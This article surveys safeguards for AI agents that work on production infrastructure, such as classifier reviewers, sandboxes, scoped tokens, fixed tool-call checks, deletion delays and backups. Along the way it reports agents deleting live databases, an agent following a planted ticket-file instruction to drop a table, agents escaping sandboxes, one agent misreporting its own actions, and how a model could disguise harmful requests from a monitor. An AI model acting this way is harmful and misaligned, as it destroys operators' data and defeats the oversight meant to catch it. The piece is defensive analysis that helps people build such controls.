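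Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them within the sandbox and asked to take 720 outside it. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user, who was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

In a separate measurement, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved themselves. The 0.9% it refused were all false alarms only if everything the staff approved was harmless. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

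Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeager actions that OpenAI had created for testing, while Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real ones. These results don't establish that Auto-review is better, because the interval for Anthropic's figure, 9% to 30%, includes 9.7%, and artificial examples may be easier to recognise. Neither company has published a test of both reviewers on the same overeager actions. Anthropic commissioned a comparison that favoured its own product, but it tested attacks planted in web pages and other text, not overeager actions, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon afterwards.

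OpenAI says Auto-review supplements a good sandbox and monitoring but doesn't guarantee safety. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

### Reviewing production changes

Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers caught few dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people review more carefully when they see a few important changes instead of many routine ones. The experiment didn't test this, and the 39% rejection rate for plans is only weak evidence for it. A person may also know things that a classifier has no access to, such as the finance team's promise to keep a database until Friday.

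Some of Anthropic's customers already use auto mode for some work and review other work themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they are posted.

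This relies on the engineer noticing that a session has reached production, which PocketOS's founder had no reason to expect from a task in staging. A rule in the settings is more dependable. Claude Code lets users require an approval prompt for particular commands, even in auto mode. The booking company could require one for every command that deploys to the live site or changes its database. A developer might then see three prompts a week instead of 100 a day and could spend five minutes on each. But these rules match the text of a command, so they may miss a script that does the same thing under another name.

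The prompt should also go to someone with authority over the system, who may not be the developer running the agent.

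## Which limits hold whatever the agent decides?

A permission prompt works only if someone reads it, and a reviewing classifier can misjudge an action. Other limits hold whatever the agent decides. If the booking company's database doesn't let the agent's account delete tables, a delete command fails even if the developer has clicked "approve" and the agent has concluded that the table is a test copy.

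### Separate accounts for test and production

The first limit is the separation of test and production. If the company keeps them in separate cloud accounts, each with its own logins, network and databases, an agent in the test account has no login for the live database. This protects well against accidental damage, because an agent that assumes everything it can reach is a test copy will be right.

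When Replit's agent wiped Jason Lemkin's data in July 2025, one database served preview, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit now gives each app two databases, and its agent can change only the development one. The agent can still read live data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date, so it can investigate a fault without being able to make it worse.

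The separation has gaps. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename, publishing drops that column's data. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy of production, and waits for approval, but a person still has to notice the problem before approving. A user may also connect an outside database, which Replit's restriction presumably doesn't cover. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss.

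The main drawback of a test environment is upkeep. AWS advises making it resemble production closely enough to give valid results, with its own memory stores and tool connections. Someone has to update it whenever production changes. If nobody does, developers have a good reason to test on the live system instead.

### Short-lived credentials for one task

An agent that must work on production needs a credential. Under least privilege, the developer who wants "old-checkout" deleted would give the agent a token that can delete only that branch and expires in 15 minutes.

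If access tokens expire, an old token that an agent finds in an unrelated file, as PocketOS's agent did, would no longer work. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even a token that expires after 15 minutes leaves enough time for a similar one. Until the token expires, only its scope limits the damage.

Many services can't issue a token narrow enough for one task. Railway's narrowest ordinary token covers a whole environment within a project. A company can work around this by writing a small service that holds the broad token and carries out only a few operations for the agent. The company then has to maintain that service and decide what each kind of task requires. Long jobs also stop when a token expires unless something renews it.

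Railway offers agents a connection that leaves no token on the user's disk. The user logs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent can access, and the tokens are short-lived. The connection offers only a fixed set of tools, but if any of them can delete or replace something, an agent can use it on the wrong target within those projects. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set means an agent can't "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

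### Sandboxes and network limits

The operating system enforces a sandbox, so the sandbox also restricts any script the agent writes and any program that script starts. Checks inside the agent's own software are weaker against these scripts and programs. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites NVIDIA security guidance warning that an application can no longer monitor what happens once it hands control to another program.

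A sandbox that permits an address lets through harmful requests to it as well as good ones. In one of Uchibeke's examples, an agent is allowed to spend up to $100 per payment but tries to charge $500. The sandbox lets the agent contact the payment service, so the charge goes through. Likewise, an agent allowed to contact its cloud host could delete a volume there.

Some sandboxes inspect each request more closely. ceLLMate, a system for agents that use a web browser, translates web requests into actions and blocks any that its rules don't allow. Uchibeke reports that ceLLMate stopped all 12 simulated attacks in a test and slowed the browser by 7% to 15%. The test was small and covered only attacks, not honest mistakes.

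A sandbox starts in a fraction of a second, but keeping its list of permitted addresses up to date takes much more effort because agents constantly need new packages and documentation. Each exception could also give an agent a way out. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their sandboxes through a shared service for installing software, which OpenAI had provided so that they could work.

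### A fixed check before each tool call

Before the harness runs a tool call, an ordinary program can check the call against written rules and refuse it. No model takes part in the decision, so the same request always gets the same answer, and the agent can't change it by arguing. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) states formally that if the check is correct and every action has to pass through it, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action to run, though the model may still propose it.

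Checking whether an agent should perform a particular action on a particular table is different from checking its password. In a demonstration described in *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026), an agent in Cursor was working on a developer's ticket when it loaded a small file of instructions for handling tickets. The file contained an instruction to delete a table of insurance claims, and the agent followed it. The agent's login was valid, and nothing checked whether it should be deleting that table. Migdal's employer sells software that makes such checks, and the instruction was planted for the demonstration. But a database would also carry out a deletion that an agent requested by mistake, because it checks only that the login is valid and the command is permitted.

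Suppose the booking company wants to delete vol-27, a storage volume left over from an old staging database. The manager responsible for staging approves the deletion at 14:00, and the approval lasts 30 minutes. At 14:10 the agent confuses two identifiers and asks to delete vol-72, which holds the live bookings. It is using a token that covers the company's whole account, so the host would accept the request. A fixed check compares the request with the approval first:

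| Question | The approval | The request | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Agent session 318, for one developer | Agent session 318 | Yes |
| Which action? | Delete a volume | Delete a volume | Yes |
| Which exact target? | vol-27 | vol-72 | No |
| Which environment? | Staging | Production, according to the host | No |
| Whose approval? | The staging manager | Production needs the head of operations | No |
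| Is it still valid? | Until 14:30 | 14:10 | Yes |

A single "no" is enough to refuse the request. The token shows only that the sender has a credential for the account and that the account may delete volumes. It contains nothing about vol-27, the manager or 14:30. If several people and agents share the token, it also doesn't identify which of them sent the request.

As with a permission prompt, the software must get the environment from the host, not from the agent. The host's records can be wrong too. If they list "bookings-test" as a test database although the live site uses it, all six answers match and the deletion takes the site down. A further rule against deleting any database with open connections could prevent this.

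An approval can also go out of date before it expires. Suppose a colleague connects the live site to vol-27 at 14:15, and the agent sends its approved request to delete the volume at 14:20. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that checks the relevant facts again when the agent uses the approval. If a required fact is missing, unknown, out of date or contradicted by another source, the system refuses the request. Each approval covers one fully specified action and works once. "Delete the old volumes" would not qualify, because it leaves the agent to choose the targets.

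*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a related design. The server first checks whether the agent may use the tool at all, then whether it holds an unexpired certificate of what the user asked for. Next, the server estimates what the action would do and compares that with the certificate. A "legacy" mode skips the certificate check and the comparison, which is convenient while a company is switching over. The company should set a date for turning this mode off, because PocketOS lost its database through an older entry point that lacked a newer protection.

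### Which of these checks have been tested?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested a small program for money transfers. It gave the specified result in 34 prepared cases and 15 further checks. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same approval at once, and exactly one succeeded. This shows that the rule allowing each approval to be used only once can work as designed. The researchers, who work for a security company, say the results don't show that the program is ready for production. They didn't test infrastructure changes such as the deletion of vol-27.

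Uchibeke's evidence comes from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, they succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, but that policy gave the agent no permitted actions and a spending limit of $0, so an honest customer couldn't have made a transfer either. The contest shows that people could persuade the model, but that this didn't change what the check allowed. It doesn't show whether a policy can stop bad transfers and let good ones through. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check.

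*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative test, because it also measured whether the agents could still do their job. The agents served simulated bank customers and had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything. In one version, the surrounding software tracked the phase of the conversation and allowed changes only in the later phases. When the software got the phase wrong, an agent could make a change without verifying the customer. The researchers then attached the verification rule directly to the tools that make changes. Unauthorised changes fell to zero (0 of 467), and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

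The design nearly guarantees the zero, because the tool refuses to run before verification. The more useful finding is that the rule did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Where the rule sits also matters, because a check that depends on a guess about the situation can fail when the guess is wrong, just as an agent can.

An agent could verify the customer correctly and still take the wrong action, such as closing the wrong account. On the same benchmark, the best model in the original study solved only about 40% of tasks, even when it had all the right documents.

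Uchibeke's check adds little delay, with a median of 53 milliseconds, not counting the time to reach the server. The bigger obstacle is that people have to write the rules and change them when the business changes. Uchibeke's software also can't yet pass a doubtful request to a person for approval, so companies that want this have to build it themselves. And the software checks each call separately, so it lets through a series of small actions that add up to a large one.

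### Rate and quantity limits

The lockout test is such a series, because each of its 1,000 login attempts is an ordinary request that almost any rule would allow. A cap on requests per second wouldn't have helped. If the company had allowed an agent to lock at most five accounts an hour, the agent would have removed 150 user-minutes of access in that hour (5 accounts × 30 minutes) instead of 6,000, and the approved test on one disposable account would still have gone ahead.

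A cap also has to leave room for legitimate work. The Claude Code user who lost about 48,000 files had given the agent a job that required deleting about 7,300. A cap of 100 deletions would have interrupted that job 73 times, and he would probably have turned the cap off. A cap of 8,000 would have stopped the agent long before it reached 55,500 deletions, though some of the 8,000 would still have been his working files.

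Counting actions doesn't help when one action does all the damage, as at PocketOS. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a system at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, that estimates the blast radius instead. Its agents repair faults in network equipment. Before each repair, the system works out:

- which services and customers would suffer if the repair went wrong
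- whether spare equipment could carry the load
- whether other repairs already under way would add to the effect

If the result is above a threshold, the system blocks the repair and passes it to an engineer. It also limits how often agents act and how many devices they can affect at once. The device limit matters when many agents work in parallel, because together they could take down a region even if each stayed within its own cap.

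Malik, who works on Azure's network, reports that agents resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories, that fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary, and that none of the unnecessary ones affected customers. These results are valuable because they come from live equipment, but Malik doesn't report the number of incidents. If the agents made 100 repairs without harming a customer, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3%. After 10,000 repairs, the upper limit would be about 0.03%. Malik also doesn't separate the effect of the blast-radius check from that of the other safeguards.

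Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run networks and computer systems. It reports fairly strong evidence for agents that read records and diagnose faults, and much less for agents that change settings or act on their own. Network engineers have well-tested ways to check a change before making it, but that doesn't show that an agent has used them successfully.

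### Delayed deletion

If a deletion passes every check, a delay can still save the data. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions sent through its API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. Replit keeps a deleted production database for seven days, and the owner can get it back by contacting support.

Two other hosts have made similar changes, though neither connects them with an AI agent. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups along with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default, or up to 60 days if the customer chooses. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a change from early 2026. When a customer deletes a storage volume with certain commands, Snowflake first takes a snapshot, then deletes the snapshot later.

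A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion before it ends. PocketOS's founder noticed within minutes. But if an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday and nobody works that weekend, a 48-hour delay runs out on Sunday, 16 hours before staff arrive at 9:00 on Monday. A seven-day delay would cover the weekend, and Railway's 48 hours would be ample if an alert reached someone on duty.

The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay. ScyllaDB lets customers switch off retention through its API by setting the number of days to zero. An agent carrying out a cleanup might do this to finish it, so the credential that allows deletion should not also allow changes to the retention setting.

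Deletion delays usually cover only whole volumes or databases, so a delay doesn't start when an agent empties a table. The host or the customer also pays for a few more days of storage for data that nobody wants, and a company that has promised to erase a guest's details has to allow for the delay.

### Backups the agent can't reach

The company needs a backup to recover an emptied table. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds. Volume snapshots return the database to a fixed time, such as last night. Point-in-time recovery also records every change, so the company can return the database to the minute before the mistake. It covers about four weeks, starting from when the company turns it on. The third kind is a copy that the company exports and stores elsewhere.

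Only an exported copy survives if the volume or the whole project is deleted. Railway's guide still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so the new delay postpones that loss but doesn't prevent it. A company that relies on snapshots alone has about two days to notice the deletion before it loses them too.

Exported copies are cheap. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for storage. If the booking company exports 20 gigabytes every night and keeps 30 copies, it stores 600 gigabytes and pays $9 a month, plus a charge for uploading them. It could still lose up to a day of bookings, because a copy made at 3:00 contains no bookings made after that.

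A copy protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. Railway's guide allows customers to keep the copies in another storage area on Railway, but an agent with an account-wide token might be able to reach that too, so a different provider is safer. The guide also suggests having the backup script delete old copies, so the script's credential can delete backups. It would be better to let the storage provider remove old copies automatically and give the script a credential that can only add new ones.

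Railway's guide calls a backup "unverified" until someone has restored it, and sets out a drill for doing so. The user restores a copy into an empty database, compares the number of rows in each table with production, and looks for a few recent records. The user also notes how long the restore took and how old the copy was. If the restore took six hours and the copy was 20 hours old, the company knows that losing the database means six hours offline and up to 20 hours of missing bookings.

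On Railway, restoring a snapshot removes every newer one. Someone who is unsure when the damage happened and starts with last month's snapshot would lose the more recent ones, although Railway waits for the user to confirm before it applies the change.

### What a restore can't bring back

Deleting a file from a public site doesn't delete any copies that others have downloaded. OpenAI's agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, and restoring the original from a backup can't undo that exposure. A company can cancel a leaked password but has no similar remedy for a leaked guest list.

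Messages also can't be fully undone. If an agent e-mails 200 guests that their booking is cancelled, some will book another hotel before the correction arrives. Restoring data doesn't recover lost time either. Lemkin recovered his database, but heise online reports that he estimated his loss at about 100 hours of work, and that the app was only a demonstration. PocketOS got its data back after the drivers had already arrived at the counter.

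For actions like these, the protection has to come before the action. A network limit can stop data from leaving, and a quantity limit can stop the 200 e-mails after the first five. A company can also make some of these actions reversible. If its mail system holds every bulk message for ten minutes, someone can cancel the batch before a guest reads it.

### Do tight limits make agents useless?

An agent that needs permission for everything saves little work, and people in a hurry remove limits that get in their way. One of the agent builders interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that everyone knows skipping safeguards is dangerous, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Another said that rules written to support a weak model became "shackles" once the model improved. Uchibeke cites an industry survey in which 27.2% of engineering teams had abandoned the authorisation system that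 came with their agent software and written their own. The original system evidently didn't suit them, though their replacements may be better or worse.

This is a serious objection to applying the same limit to every action. It is much weaker against limits that depend on what the action could do:

| Kind of action | Examples at the booking company | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Search the logs, list a database's connections | Nothing, except for passwords and guests' personal details |
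| A change that someone can undo | Edit code, delete an unused volume that the host keeps for seven days | A log entry, a quantity limit and a tested way to undo it |
| A change that nobody can undo | E-mail all guests, publish data, erase the last backup | A named person's approval of that exact action, with an expiry time |

Letting agents read freely makes them safer as well as more useful, because an agent has to look things up to discover that "bookings-test" is live despite its name. Passwords and tokens are the exception, because an agent that reads one can use it, as PocketOS's agent did.

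Few actions would need approval. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need about eight approvals. If each takes five minutes to read carefully, a manager would spend 40 minutes a day on them. This is still a burden, but eight requests are few enough to read properly. The company can reduce the number further by making more actions reversible. For example, if a host delays deletions by seven days, the agent can remove an unused volume without a manager's approval.

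The company still has to classify actions as reversible or irreversible, and it shouldn't leave this to the agent. Deleting a volume, for example, is reversible only if the host delays the deletion. A sensible default is to treat an action as irreversible until someone has shown that they can undo it.

An agent's access can also grow as it proves reliable. Malik describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second, a person approves each action beforehand, and at the third, a person reviews actions afterwards. At the fourth, the agent works alone on approved kinds of incident, and at the fifth, it may also revise its own procedures. An agent moves up only after a sustained good record, and the system automatically moves it down if its failures on one kind of incident pass a threshold. Bilal and colleagues also use levels of autonomy, defining each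 by which tools can read, which can make changes, and which checks the agent can't bypass.

A good record on common faults shows little about how an agent will handle rare ones, so restarting 500 routers correctly shouldn't qualify it to delete databases. At the highest of Malik's levels, an agent that revises its own procedures could remove a step that prevents a rare disaster, because that step hardly ever appears to do anything. The agent should therefore not be able to edit the limits on its blast radius.

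Agent builders seem to accept this kind of limit. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk rules outside the prompt, through restricted access, sandboxes, checks on tool calls and human authorisation. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure effectiveness, but the respondents are people whose work slows down when the limits are too tight.

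### Do the hosts' safeguards work?

Some hosts offer parts of a graduated system. Railway's dashboard collects changes into a batch that takes effect only when the user presses "deploy". Abdelwahab writes that Railway's built-in agent stages every destructive operation the same way. Replit holds database changes until the user approves them. After the Kiro interruption, AWS began requiring a second engineer's review for production access.

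Two complaints on Railway's public forum give a little evidence about staging. In danniel-porto's *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a user reports asking the built-in agent why a database had crashed. The agent said it had erased the volume and created a new one. An automated reply said the user's screenshots showed both changes as "discarded", so they had never taken effect. If that is right, staging saved the data, and the agent misreported what it had done.

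In the other complaint, johanstivenrengifo's *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user asked the same agent to look into a connection error. The user says it deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 megabytes of backups, and left an empty disk in their place. The user later marked the complaint as solved, with no public explanation. Either the user pressed "deploy" without reading the batch, in which case staging failed as an unread permission prompt does, or the agent had a way to bypass staging.
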